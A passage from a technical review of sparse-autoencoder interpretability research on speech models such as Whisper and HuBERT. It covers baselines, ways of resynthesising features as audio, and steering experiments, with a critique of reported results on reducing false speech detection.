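Some established tests are unreliable in other ways. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for language-model SAEs. It repeated each measurement on the same SAE with different random seeds, compared scores with the truth on synthetic data, and checked whether the scores could distinguish SAEs at different stages of training. Two tests failed more than one of these checks at their usual settings. One of them, Targeted Probe Perturbation, removes the features for one class and measures whether classifiers for other classes still work. The experiment that removed the letter "A" from HuBERT has a similar design, so the same checks are worth running on it.

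### What the control would require in audio

An audio version of the frozen baselines would use AudioSAE's training mixture, dictionary size and sparsity. Training normal SAEs and three baselines, with three seeds for each, would take 12 runs per model. Aparin and colleagues trained the SAEs for all layers in parallel, so these runs would produce 144 SAEs for Whisper small.

The control would also need SAEs trained on a copy of Whisper with random weights. This copy still receives the spectrogram, in which "s" has much more energy at high frequencies than "m", so features for hissing, loudness or silence might appear without any learning in the encoder. Features that respond to the same phoneme in different voices, or distinguish silence before speech from silence after it, would be better evidence that Whisper learned them. An SAE trained directly on short pieces of spectrogram would help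 identify features that can be found without the encoder.

The search for features that detect laughter, whispering and other labelled sounds would also have to change. Aparin and colleagues tried many thresholds for each feature and report no separate set of recordings for checking the best-scoring combinations. Following *SAE-Audit*, researchers could choose the feature and threshold on half of the recordings and calculate F1 on the other half, with different speakers in each. They would run the same search on the frozen SAEs, to give them the same number of chances to match a label by luck.

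Stability needs its own baseline, which two SAEs with different frozen decoders could provide. Their decoder directions are unrelated, so any matches between them would come from padding, frequently active features and the trained encoders alone. If these SAEs shared 30% of their features at HuBERT's layer 12, the 51% shared by normally trained SAEs would be much less impressive than if the baseline were 2%.

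The phoneme test is the most urgent one to repeat, because it counts a frame as correct if any of the frame's active features has the right label. If SAEs with frozen decoders also scored close to 0.92 on Whisper, that score would be weak evidence about the directions that normal training finds.

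## Turning features back into sound

Researchers can make a feature audible by playing real recordings in which it is active, or by synthesising a sound from the feature itself. A real recording also contains sounds and qualities that don't affect the feature. A synthetic sound avoids this problem but may contain artefacts of the synthesis method.

| Method | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
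| Playback | Recordings that activate the feature | The same recordings, louder around the active frame |
| Averaging | Spectrograms around active frames | One average spectrogram |
| Decoding | Activation vectors | Audio from a generator |
| Masking | A recording and a classifier's activations | The recording with some parts removed |
| Optimisation | Noise | A sound that produces chosen activations |

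### Playback and averaging

In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, Reid used the same amplified playback for SAE features as for neurons, raising the volume around the frame where activation peaked. This gave labels such as "r", "n" and "p" for features in the last block of Whisper tiny, and "l" and "an/in/on" for features in the block before it.

The listener hears natural sound, but amplification also draws attention to the loudest part of the clip. If a feature responds to a preceding "m", that part will be the vowel after the "m". Reid acknowledges that the method may bias labels towards the dataset, and leaves synthesising sounds by optimisation to future work.

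Aparin and colleagues averaged spectrograms instead. They centred a one-second log-mel window on each active frame and averaged the windows cell by cell. With Whisper's settings, each window has 100 columns and 80 rows. The result is a picture, and turning it into audio would require another step because a log-mel spectrogram does not record phase (the position of each sound wave in its cycle).

Averaging preserves what the windows have in common and blurs the rest. It worked for the HuBERT features that respond to the start and end of speech because the windows shared their timing. It would work less well for a vowel spoken in many voices, because the overtones of high and low voices fall at different frequencies and would blur together. If half the windows contained a whistle at 1,000 hertz and half contained one at 2,000, the average would show both whistles at once, even though no recording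 contained both.

Averaging logarithms also makes occasional sounds look weaker. Suppose a frequency band has a power of 1 in half the windows and 0.0001 in the other half. The base-10 logarithms are 0 and −4, so their average is −2, which corresponds to a power of 0.01, whereas averaging the powers directly gives about 0.5. A sound that activates the feature in only half the windows can therefore almost disappear from the picture. Separately, subtracting the average of windows around random speech frames would remove patterns that all speech shares.

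### Decoding Whisper's vectors into audio

The only decoder OpenAI trained for Whisper's encoder outputs text. To turn the encoder's vectors back into audio, researchers must train a separate generator on pairs of vectors and recordings. Many generators first predict a mel spectrogram, which a vocoder then turns into a waveform. According to *Vocos* (2023), some newer vocoders take learned features as input instead of a spectrogram.

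*WhisperVC* (2025) describes a system of this kind that turns whispered Mandarin into normal speech. It uses the encoder of Whisper large-v3, fine-tuned on whispered and normal recordings, to produce vectors of 1,280 numbers. For whispered input, another network moves these vectors closer to those of normal speech. A generator then predicts a rough spectrogram and adds finer detail, and a vocoder turns the result into audio. Whispering does not vibrate the vocal cords, so the voiced sound in the output must come from the added networks. The system is designed to add this sound, but the addition would be misleading in a study of what Whisper's vectors contain.

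The layer that supplies the vectors matters too. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) describes a network that predicts all 3,000 columns of Whisper's spectrogram from layer 16 of large-v3's text decoder. Its output would show what acoustic detail survives in the vectors for text tokens, not what an encoder frame contains.

Glytsos and McFee (2026), in *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?*, measured how much of a recording a generator can recover from different encoders' vectors, but did not include Whisper or HuBERT. They started from Stable Audio Open, which generates audio from written descriptions, and replaced the text input with an encoder's vectors. They trained a separate copy for each encoder on about 220,000 music tracks, after removing the vocals, and tested it on five-second clips from 26,367 other tracks.

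For each reconstruction, they searched the test clips for the most similar one and checked whether it was the source. They also used an automatic tagger to choose ten musical tags for the source and ten for the reconstruction, and counted how many tags matched.

| Vectors | Found the true source | Shared tags |
|---|---|---|
| VGGish, a sound classifier | 0.4% | 73% |
| CLAP, one vector for five seconds | 0.6% | 75% |
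| CLAP, one vector per second | 2.4% | 77% |
| ConvNeXt, a sound classifier, averaged over frequency | 9.4% | 80% |
| ConvNeXt, not averaged | 35.2% | 81% |
| EnCodec | 89.4% | 85% |
| EnCodec with its own decoder | 100% | 91% |

Guessing would find the true source 0.004% of the time, so even the VGGish vectors contain some information about the particular recording. But the reconstructions from VGGish and CLAP can have the right instruments and texture with the wrong notes or timing. A listener could easily think a melody was in the vectors when it came from the generator. Glytsos and McFee don't report the tag overlap between unrelated tracks, so it is hard to tell how impressive 73% is.

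The two EnCodec rows show how much the generator itself can lose. On a measure of similarity between source and reconstruction, with 1 as a perfect score, EnCodec's own decoder scored 0.89 and the adapted generator scored 0.47. Most of the gap probably comes from the generator, although it also lacked a volume value that EnCodec's decoder normally receives. A poor reconstruction from Whisper would therefore not prove that Whisper had discarded the missing detail.

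No one appears to have published a resynthesis of an individual SAE feature from Whisper. Decoding the feature's direction alone would be risky, because the generator wasn't trained on such vectors and might produce a sound typical of its training data instead. Decoding a real recording twice would be safer, once from the SAE's full reconstruction and once after subtracting the feature's contribution. If the generator starts from random noise, both versions should use the same noise, so that any difference between them comes from the feature. Subtracting a random vector of the same length as that contribution would show how sensitive the generator is to any change. Choi and colleagues used a vocoder in a similar way to hear the effect of adding voicing to WavLM's vectors.

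### Autoencoders with a built-in decoder

Audio autoencoders such as EnCodec can turn their own vectors, called latents, back into sound. If researchers train an SAE on these latents, they can change its features and hear the result without building a generator. Paek and colleagues did this in 2025 for EnCodec, WavTokenizer and the autoencoder of DiffRhythm, a model that generates songs.

The researchers used about 31 hours of choral music, singing, drums, guitar and piano. Software measured the pitch, loudness and brightness at each moment, and the researchers divided each measurement into classes. Brightness, their stand-in for timbre, is the average frequency, weighted by energy. They trained a linear classifier to predict the class from the SAE features.

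| Property | Classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 66 | 75–87% |
| Loudness, EnCodec | 20 | 56–63% |
| Loudness, the other two | 20 | 17–49% |
| Brightness | 20 | 17–46% |

These results are well above the 1.5% or 5% that guessing would give if the classes were equally common. They do not show that the SAE helped, because Paek and colleagues do not report results for a classifier trained on the original latents.

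To change a sound, they added the classifier's weights for a target class to the features:

new features = normalise(f + αw)

Here f is the list of SAE features, w contains the weights for the target class, such as the note C5, and α sets the strength. The SAE's decoder turns the new features into latents, and the autoencoder turns those into sound. The selective changes to pitch, loudness and brightness mentioned earlier came from editing a recording of a chord, with α between 1 and 30.

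The vector w can change thousands of features at once, so the edited sound reflects a pitch class rather than a single feature. Normalising keeps the overall size of the features constant, so a large α shrinks the original features relative to the added ones. Paek and colleagues judged the edits from plotted examples and reported no listening test.

A built-in decoder still affects the sound, since the same codes can sound different through another decoder. *Vocos* reports that a replacement decoder for EnCodec's codes scored considerably better than EnCodec's own on an automatic estimate of how natural speech sounds.

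Features can also be heard through speech generators, because changing a generator's activations can alter the speech it produces. In CosyVoice3, Koriagin and colleagues found features for phonemes, laughter, stuttering and breaths. Audio features were most common in layers 16–20, while the final layer contained mostly text features. Later layers process any change made in an earlier one, so a listener hears the feature's effect on the finished speech, which may differ from the sound that activates the feature. Speech generators and autoencoders can show that SAE features are audible in principle, but they can't show what Whisper's features sound like.

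### Listenable explanations of classifiers

Before researchers applied SAEs to Whisper, others had developed ways to hear which parts of a recording led a classifier to its answer. Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, used non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes a spectrogram X as a set of frequency patterns W that become louder and quieter over time:

X ≈ WH

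Each column of W is a pattern, and each row of H gives its strength over time. Neither matrix has negative entries, so patterns can only add sound. The method has four steps:

1. Learn 100 patterns from the training recordings and keep them fixed.
2. Train a network that reads the classifier's hidden layers and predicts H. The prediction must both reconstruct the spectrogram and allow a small added network to reproduce the classifier's answer.
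3. For a new recording, select the patterns that contribute most to the predicted class.
4. Keep only those patterns' share of the spectrogram, and turn it into audio with the phase of the original recording.

If the selected patterns account for 3 units of energy at some point in the spectrogram and the others for 1, step 4 keeps 75% of the sound there.

On ESC-50, a dataset with 50 classes of everyday sounds, the added network's top prediction matched the classifier's for 65.7% of recordings. For the rest, the audio may explain a class that the classifier did not predict. When the researchers removed the selected patterns from each recording and ran the classifier again, the probability of the original class fell by a median of 11.3 percentage points, compared with less than 0.01 for an equal number of random patterns. The selected sounds therefore affected the classifier's output, but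 it could often still identify the class without them.

Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan's *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (2024) drops the fixed patterns and trains a network to choose which parts of the spectrogram to keep. Training rewards the network when the classifier gives its original answer for the kept part, and penalises it when the classifier can still give that answer for the removed part. The paper compares this method with its own adaptation of the NMF method on mixtures of two sounds. A fine-tuned version also learned to keep more of the original audio. Fifteen listeners rated examples from 0 to 100 for how well they matched the named sound, taking audio quality into account.

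| Method | Classifier gives the same answer | Classifier becomes more confident | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMF patterns | 35% | 5% | 50.8 |
| Learned mask | 81% | 61% | 64.0 |
| Learned mask, fine-tuned | 74% | 46% | 67.2 |

Listeners preferred the fine-tuned version, but it was less faithful to the classifier than the version without fine-tuning. The difference in ratings is small and comes from only five recordings, but it shows why a pleasant, recognisable sound is weak evidence of a good explanation. On single sounds with background noise, the classifier gave the same answer for only 42% of the learned mask's outputs.

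Paissan and colleagues also randomized the classifier's weights, one block at a time. The learned masks lost their focus, as they should if they depend on what the classifier has learned. GradCAM, an older method that highlights parts of the input, produced almost the same pictures as before.

Both methods explain a classifier's answer. The mask could instead be trained to preserve the activation of one SAE feature, though neither group tried this. The output would contain only sounds from the original recording, so it could show which part of a street recording activates a siren feature, but not whether a sound missing from that recording would activate it more.

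### Sounds optimised from noise

Activation maximisation searches for an input that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of work on images, compares it to training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* (2019) applies it to a speech network with this rule:

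x ← x + α∇h(x)

Here x is the input, h(x) is the neuron's activation, and the gradient ∇h(x) gives the direction in which a small change to x raises the activation fastest. Suppose the input has two numbers and h(x) = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. The gradient is (0.6, 0.8), so with a step size of α = 0.5 the input moves from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.4) and then to (0.6, 0.8), and the activation rises from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1. In this example the activation would keep rising as the input got louder, so a search over sounds needs a limit on volume.

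The search may also find inputs that no microphone would record. *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG* (2021) explains that an unconstrained search tends to produce unrealistic high-frequency patterns. To counter this, it penalised large values and abrupt changes and applied small random shifts to the input. Such penalties make the result more natural, but they also build in assumptions about how it should sound.

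*Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps* (2019) describes a search of this kind in a speech recogniser. It identifies the group of filters that respond most to each phoneme, then computes the best input for each filter and for the group together.

The search is harder for SAE features because each one is inactive in most frames, and an activation of exactly zero provides no gradient to follow. The search could instead maximise the feature's value before the SAE sets small values to zero. It could also start from a recording in which the feature is already active, although the result might keep unrelated sounds from that recording.

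Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated model metamers, which are synthetic inputs that produce nearly the same activations at some layer of a network as a natural input. They started from white noise and optimised it until the activations of the whole layer matched those for a recorded word. They accepted a metamer only if this match was far better than the match between random pairs of recordings and the network identified the same word.

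One study tested two convolutional networks trained to recognise speech. It used metamers, which are synthetic sounds made to produce nearly the same activations as a real recording at a chosen layer. Twenty people heard two-second clips and chose the word in the middle of each from 793 options. They recognised metamers from late layers much less often than those from early layers, although the networks still recognised the late-layer ones. In similar experiments with images, people could not recognise late-layer metamers even when better optimisation made the activations match closely.

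Later layers can therefore respond in the same way to sounds that people hear as completely different. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) notes that adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause mistakes) did more to help people recognise the generated inputs than the other changes Feather and colleagues tried, but did not close the gap between people and models. In vision, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that matching the late layers of several networks at once can produce recognisable images.

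Feather and colleagues did not test Whisper, whose larger and more varied training set might make its metamers easier to recognise. A sound optimised for one SAE feature could still be harder to recognise than a metamer. A metamer for a layer of Whisper small must reproduce 768 numbers at each of 1,500 frames, whereas the optimised sound only has to make one number large, so far more unnatural sounds would meet the requirement.

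If a sound optimised for an "m" feature resembled static, the label "m" could still be correct for natural speech, but it would not cover everything that activates the feature. Researchers could then run the static through HuBERT and use a phoneme probe to test whether HuBERT also represents it as an "m". Feather and colleagues found that people tend to recognise a model's metamers when other models do, so if the probe found no "m", that would suggest a quirk of Whisper.

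## Changing the transcript by steering or removing features

A feature can have a clear name and a recognisable sound without affecting the transcript. To find out whether Whisper uses a feature, researchers change its activation while the model runs and compare the transcripts. Reid used a blunter test, deleting words from Whisper's output by replacing whole frame vectors, which removed everything those vectors contained. When researchers removed the vowel "A" from HuBERT's features, they tested the effect only on a classifier, because HuBERT BASE doesn't output text.

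### Editing a feature while the model runs

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Run the audio encoder up to the chosen layer and take the activation x at each frame.
2. Use the SAE's encoder to turn x into a list of feature activations, f.
3. Change the chosen entries of f.
4. Use the SAE's decoder to turn the changed list into a new activation.
5. Put the new activation in place of x, then run the remaining layers and the text decoder.

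Setting an entry to zero is called ablation, and adding to it or multiplying it is called steering. Suppose two features are active at a frame. One has direction (1, 0) and activation 1. The other responds to "th" and has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 2.

| Change to the "th" feature | Its new activation | New vector | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | (2.2, 1.6) | 0 |
| Set to zero | 0 | (1, 0) | 2 |
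| Multiply by −1 | −2 | (−0.2, −1.6) | 4 |
| Multiply by 100 | 200 | (121, 160) | 198 |

The last two changes give the feature values outside the SAE's normal range, since its activations are never negative and rarely reach 100 times their usual size. Later layers then receive vectors unlike any they processed in training, so their output may reveal little about how they normally use the feature.

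Step 5 also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the original activation was (2.3, 1.6), the missing 0.1 disappears even when nobody changes a feature. Researchers can keep it by adding only the difference between the changed features f′ and the original ones:

new x = x + W_dec (f′ − f)

Setting "th" to zero would then give (1.1, 0). In the experiments on Whisper described below, the researchers used the full replacement instead.

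### Adding a dense vector

An older method needs no SAE. Like the voicing vectors of Choi and colleagues, its steering vector is the difference between two average activations, one from recordings where the model behaves as researchers want and one from recordings where it does not. Researchers multiply this vector by a strength α and add it to every frame. They call the vector dense because nearly all its coordinates are nonzero.

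Editing SAE features seems more precise, but it can amount to almost the same thing. If the researchers add fixed amounts to the features, given by a list s and a strength α, the SAE's decoder produces:

W_dec (f + αs) + b_dec = x̂ + αW_dec s

The last term does not contain f, so it is the same at every frame, apart from any rescaling of the activations. This kind of SAE steering therefore replaces x with its reconstruction and adds one dense vector. It differs from the older method mainly in how researchers choose that vector.

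Subtracting 1 from a feature that is inactive in a frame gives it an activation of −1. This adds the opposite of the feature's direction, rather than removing the feature in the usual sense. Multiplication and ablation are more selective because they leave a frame unchanged if the feature is inactive there.

### Turning down "th" and adding commas

Sadov demonstrated feature editing on one recording. In his 200-feature dictionary for Whisper tiny, feature 30 seemed to respond to "th". When he set its factor to −1, "th" disappeared from several parts of the transcript. If the factor multiplies the feature's activation, setting it to −1 reverses the feature's contribution and moves the vector twice as far as ablation would.

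He then ran the same recording through large-v3 and turned up feature 7744, which responds to comma-like pauses, by a factor of 100. The transcript gained many commas.

Both changes match the features' labels, which is encouraging because damage to a random part of the model would be unlikely to affect only "th" or only commas. But Sadov does not count how many other words changed. The dictionary for Whisper tiny is so small that the reconstruction may also have altered some words before he changed feature 30.

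Multiplying the activation of feature 7744 affects only frames where the feature is already active, so most of the new commas should fall at gaps between words where it had some activation. If they appeared in the middle of phrases spoken without a break, the cause might be a general disturbance. Word error rate would not register the new commas, because the usual standardisation of transcripts removes punctuation.

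Sadov also describes a more demanding test but does not report trying it. In this test, turning up an "l" feature would make Whisper write "log" instead of "dog". That result would show that a feature can replace one sound with another, whereas the "th" experiment shows only that a sound can disappear.

### Steering Whisper away from false detections of speech

Aparin and colleagues used steering in AudioSAE for a practical purpose, to stop Whisper small from detecting speech in recordings that contain none. Their procedure has four steps:

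1. Run Whisper on recordings without speech and label each one a false detection if its no-speech probability is below 0.5.
2. Train logistic regression to predict these labels from the SAE features.
3. Keep the 100 features with the largest weights, whether positive or negative.
4. At every frame, subtract α from the features with positive weights and add α to those with negative weights.

If a feature's weight is 0.8, for example, its presence makes a false detection more likely, so its entry in s is −1. A feature with a weight of −0.3 gets +1. The size of the weight affects only whether a feature is among the 100.

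The classifier predicted about as well from 100 features as from all 6,144. On FSD50K, its F1 score was 0.73 with 100 features, 0.72 with all of them and 0.35 with one. The researchers also tested the steering on general noise from MUSAN and on WHAM!, a collection of background noise. The table gives the share of recordings with a false detection, and the WER on clearly read English audiobooks.

| Condition | MUSAN | FSD50K | WHAM! | Average | WER |
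|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small, unchanged | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 5.1% |
| SAE reconstruction only | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 5.2% |
| Dense vector, α = 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 5.3% |
| SAE steering, α = 1 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 5.5% |
| SAE steering, α = 3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 98.4% |

With α = 1, steering greatly reduced false detections but slightly lowered accuracy. With α = 3, it almost eliminated false detections but made transcripts of real speech unusable. An empty transcript has a WER of 100%, so Whisper may have produced almost no text, although the paper does not describe the output.

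### How much of the reduction comes from steering

Aparin and colleagues report a 70% reduction in false detections, from 0.37 to 0.11. This compares the steered model with the unchanged one, so it includes the effect of passing activations through the SAE. That step alone lowered the average from 0.37 to about 0.30, mostly because of a large drop on WHAM! that the researchers could not explain. The fall due to steering is:

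(0.303 − 0.117) / 0.303 = 62%

The paper's main table obscures this because its column for the SAE without steering contains almost exactly the values that the appendix gives for Whisper without the SAE.

Part of the remaining 62% may reflect the choice of settings. The researchers tried vectors from three collections, several numbers of features and three strengths, then picked the best combination using the same collections on which they report results. But the chosen vector came from FSD50K alone, and it also worked well on the other two collections. On WHAM!, it did better than the SAE vector computed from WHAM! itself (0.14 against 0.29).

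### Was the dense vector a fair comparison?

SAE steering with α = 1 beat the dense vector, but Aparin and colleagues did not test the dense vector above α = 3. At α = 3, it had hardly affected WER, and false detections were still falling. On WHAM!, for example, they went from 0.47 to 0.44 to 0.32 as α rose from 0.5 to 1 to 3. A stronger dense vector might have matched the SAE's result with the same effect on WER.

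The vectors may also have had very different lengths. The researchers scaled the dense vector to length 1, so with α = 3 it moves an activation by 3. If the SAE's directions also have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the length of the steering vector is α times the square root of the number of features:

| SAE features | α | Length under this assumption | Average false detections | WER |
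|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 9.5 | 0.19 | 5.4% |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.12 | 5.5% |
| 100 | 3 | 30 | 0.01 | 98.4% |

On these figures, even the milder SAE vectors are more than three times as long as the dense one. The paper does not report the true lengths, which may differ because the directions overlap and the SAE works on rescaled activations.

The direction of a steering vector matters as well as its length. With 100 features and α = 3, a vector computed from MUSAN gave a WER of 13.9% and kept average false detections at 0.02, while one computed from FSD50K gave a WER of 98.4%. The dense vector computed from WHAM! raised false detections on WHAM! from 0.51 to 0.57. These results do not establish that SAE features provide better directions than a dense vector of the same length.

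### A threshold instead of a transcript

Whether a recording counts as a false detection depends only on the no-speech probability, so steering can remove the false detection without removing the invented words. Suppose the decoder transcribes the sound of rain as "Thank you for watching" with a no-speech probability of 0.45. If steering raises the probability to 0.55, the recording no longer counts as a false detection, even if the text is the same. Whisper's standard filter would still keep that text because its threshold is 0.6.

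According to the appendix, steering hardly raised the no-speech probability on real speech, so the researchers rely on WER to detect damage. If this was also true with α = 3, Whisper was still detecting speech while getting nearly every word wrong. However, one figure's caption describes a shift in the no-speech probability towards 1 on the same recordings.

The paper is inconsistent about whether the layer is the last or the eighth of 12, which also matters for steering. A change after layer 8 passes through four more blocks, which can amplify or cancel it, while a change in the last layer reaches the text decoder almost directly.

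### A larger study from June 2026

In their follow-up, Aparin and colleagues steered both Whisper small and large-v3. They used 61,896 recordings to compute vectors and choose settings, and a separate 26,963 for the final test. About a third of the test recordings came from UrbanSound8K, a collection of city sounds that they had not used for tuning.

They also used a stricter measure, which counts a recording as a false transcription unless Whisper's own filter would discard it. The filter combines the no-speech probability with the average log-probability of the text. This measure is closer to what a user would see, but it still doesn't take the words into account. A confident empty transcript could count as false, and steering could "correct" a recording just by making the decoder less confident in the same sentence.

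The researchers left clips labeled as human voices or music in the FSD50K part of the full test set. Their dataset table implies 1,104 such clips, or 4% of the full set. Even if all of them contained clear speech, they would not account for the main results.

The researchers again used logistic regression to choose the features, but they adjusted each feature in proportion to its average activation, comparing an additive method with a multiplicative one. Suppose a feature that promotes false transcriptions has an average activation of 0.2, and α is 3. The additive method subtracts 0.6 at every frame, so an activation of 0.9 becomes 0.3 and an activation of 0 becomes −0.6. The multiplicative method divides each activation by 3, so 0.9 also becomes 0.3 but 0 stays at 0.

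They chose the additive method because it reduced false transcriptions more when only a few features were used. They attribute this to its ability to change inactive features. That ability also makes the method harder to interpret, since much of its effect may come from negative activations that never occur in normal use.

The final settings were 25 features with α = 3 for Whisper small and 10 features with α = 5 for large-v3, except that steering two layers of large-v3 used α = 3.5. The Mandarin results are for AISHELL-1, a collection of sentences read aloud.

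| Model and steering | False transcriptions | Clear English, WER | Mandarin, CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, none | 72.6% | 3.50% | 26.98% |
| Small, dense, layer 12 | 65.6% | 3.53% | 32.95% |
| Small, dense, layers 6, 9 and 12 | 40.6% | 4.98% | 39.67% |
| Small, SAE, layer 11 | 38.1% | 4.12% | 35.70% |
| Small, SAE, layer 12 | 14.1% | 4.45% | 92.98% |
| Large-v3, none | 86.9% | 2.11% | 10.54% |
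| Large-v3, dense, layer 32 | 82.4% | 4.11% | 14.21% |
| Large-v3, SAE, layer 32 | 29.0% | 2.38% | 39.27% |
| Large-v3, SAE, layers 26 and 32 | 27.3% | 3.70% | 66.24% |

SAE steering also reduced false transcriptions on new kinds of sound. On UrbanSound8K, steering in the last layer of Whisper small lowered the rate from 67.1% to 8.7%. Steering probably accounts for nearly all of this fall, because the SAE without steering barely changed the model's rate on the full test set (72.61% against 72.63%, averaged over layers). For large-v3, the SAE alone lowered the rate from 86.9% to 78.7% on average.

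SAE steering has the clearest advantage over dense steering in large-v3, where SAE steering in layer 32 led to fewer false transcriptions and a lower English WER. In Whisper small, the size of the advantage depends on which configurations one compares. Steering three layers with dense vectors gave about as many false transcriptions as SAE steering in layer 11, but somewhat higher error rates in English and Mandarin.

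Classifiers predicted false transcriptions about as well from the original activations as from SAE features, which suggests that the SAE did not uncover hidden information. Averaged over layers, the AUROC for Whisper small was 0.76 with the original activations and 0.74 with SAE features. For large-v3, it was 0.77 and 0.80. The SAE may instead have helped by providing a better direction for steering. If so, adding the same vector to the original activation would keep the benefit and avoid the SAE's reconstruction errors. Aparin and colleagues do not report trying this.

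The results also depended heavily on the layer. When the researchers applied the same settings to layer 1 of Whisper small, false transcriptions fell to 0.9% but WER on clear English rose to 124%, which shows that a low rate of false transcriptions can easily result from breaking the model.

Aparin and colleagues compared their method with Calm-Whisper, which changes a few attention heads in the decoder of large-v3. On UrbanSound8K, the false transcription rate was 24.1% with these heads switched off and 15.5% with them retrained. With SAE steering, it was 30.7% using one layer and 19.9% using two. Retraining also reduced accuracy on clear English speech the least, with a WER of 2.19%. However, Calm-Whisper had used UrbanSound8K to find the heads, which gave it an advantage on this test.

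### The cost for real speech

The damage to real speech was small only for English and only in some settings, although the abstract of the follow-up describes it as small. For large-v3, the abstract gives the result of steering two layers, which caused 75% more errors on clear English than the unchanged model made. Steering only layer 32 reduced false transcriptions by nearly as much, with 13% more errors.

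In Whisper small, steering in layer 12 gave the fewest false transcriptions but raised WER on all three English tests, including from 10.28% to 11.34% on harder audiobooks and from 9.60% to 12.38% on other read sentences. These results don't support the researchers' statement that steering consistently improved WER on English. Without steering, the SAE lowered WER on both the audiobooks and the read sentences.

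In Mandarin, the same setting made transcripts almost useless, with a CER of 93%. The reconstruction alone gave a CER of 36%, averaged over layers, so it accounts for only part of the errors. The features had been chosen for their relation to false transcriptions of noise, but changing them evidently also removed information that Whisper needs to transcribe Mandarin. Steering in layer 11 left the CER at about the level of the reconstruction alone, so steering does not always do this damage.

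WER and CER may also miss a problem that users would notice, which is that a filter meant to discard noise can discard real speech too. Aparin and colleagues define a measure for this, the share of speech recordings that Whisper's filter would reject, but they compare steering methods only by WER and CER. Steering that makes the decoder less confident could increase the share of speech rejected even if the words were still correct.

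### Replacing encoder activations with white noise

In their experiment with phrases such as "white lice", Glazer and colleagues changed the encoder of large-v3 without using features. For each of the 153 sentences with a contextual error, they mixed activations from white noise into the run:

new activation = (1 − α) × original activation + α × activation for white noise

Glazer and colleagues did this for one component at a time, such as the attention or the MLP in one layer. Changing encoder components restored the spoken word in 130 of the 153 cases (85%), and changing decoder components restored it in 126 (82%). Together, the two approaches restored it in 136 cases.

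Surprisingly, adding noise to a speech recogniser can correct its errors, and the paper concludes from this that the bias arises within the encoder. But if 136 is the number of sentences that at least one approach restored, then 120 responded to both approaches and only ten to the encoder approach alone. The result is therefore compatible with a bias that depends on both parts of the model.

The number of attempts matters too. The paper does not specify whether a sentence counted as restored if a single replacement succeeded. Suppose that was the rule, and the researchers tried two components in each of the 32 encoder layers. If each replacement had an independent 3% chance of tipping an ambiguous word back to the correct one, the probability of at least one success would be:

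1 − 0.97⁶⁴ = 86%

Real replacements are not independent, but the calculation shows that a high total could come from many small disturbances. Applying the same replacements to sentences that Whisper had transcribed correctly would show how often they turn a correct word into a wrong one. If that happened about as often as the reverse, the noise would be disturbing close decisions in general rather than removing a bias towards context.

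### Skipping the last encoder layers

Glazer and colleagues also applied the encoder's final normalisation step to the output of earlier encoder layers, then passed the result directly to the text decoder. They tested this on 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese.

| Last encoder layer used | Typical output of large-v3 |
|---|---|
| 0–22 | Nothing, or isolated punctuation |
| 20–27 | Sometimes a fluent phrase that starts like the recording and then departs from it |
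| 27–30 | Repetition, most often at layer 30 |
| 31–32 | A normal transcript |

In one example, the speaker said "Yes, I need repose", and the transcript from layer 26 was "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." In another, from the appendix of Glazer and colleagues' paper, the transcript from layer 30 repeated "They worry me" over and over. The pattern doesn't apply to every Whisper model and language, since Shim and colleagues obtained better Javanese transcripts from layer 29 of large-v2.

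The text decoder was trained to use only the output of the encoder's last layer. When it receives other vectors, it may produce no text, repeated text or a plausible sentence. Steering can also push vectors outside the range the decoder was trained on, so a fluent new transcript is weak evidence that researchers have changed a meaningful feature.

Qwen2-Audio has the same encoder as large-v3, but its output from earlier layers was quite different. It produced the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" at least once for 390 of the 400 recordings, whatever the language. Glazer and colleagues think that Qwen2-Audio memorised the sentence from a dataset of emotional speech. Since the encoders are the same, the sentence must come largely from the language model that takes the encoder's vectors as input.

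### Controls for a causal claim

Steering clearly affects Whisper's output. To show that particular features cause a particular effect, researchers also have to rule out other explanations:

| Other explanation | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| The SAE's reconstruction changed the output | The same layer and recordings, with no feature changed |
| Any features would have worked | Random features that are active about as often |
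| Any change of this size would have worked | Random directions of the same length |
| The model has become worse at detecting all speech | Quiet and noisy speech, and other languages |

Neither steering study by Aparin and colleagues reports results for random features or random directions. The original paper's comparison with random features covered only its classifiers. As controls in related experiments, Nakai and colleagues fixed random neurons when they changed the output language of SeamlessM4T, and Yanuka and colleagues shifted activations through random subspaces.

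A simple version for AudioSAE would keep the same 100 features but assign their plus and minus signs at random, then rescale the result to the original vector's length. Repeating this 20 times would give a range of false detection rates. If the random vectors left the average rate near 0.30, the fall to 0.12 would be good evidence for the chosen direction. If many of them also lowered it to 0.12, the identity of the features would matter little.

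For practical use, the most important missing test of steering is on noisy speech. The researchers selected features by comparing non-speech recordings with each other, so the classifier never had to distinguish noise from speech over noise. Steering could therefore stop Whisper from transcribing a faint voice in traffic. The harder English audiobooks in the follow-up do not test this well, because their difficulty comes mainly from the speakers. Mixing clear speech with WHAM! noise at several volumes would show whether steering starts to delete words as the noise gets louder.

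A four-second recording fills 200 of Whisper's 1,500 frames, and the other 1,300 are padding. Additive steering changes all of them, so part of the fall in false transcriptions could come from changing the padding rather than the recording. Steering only the first 200 frames, and then only the rest, would separate the two effects.

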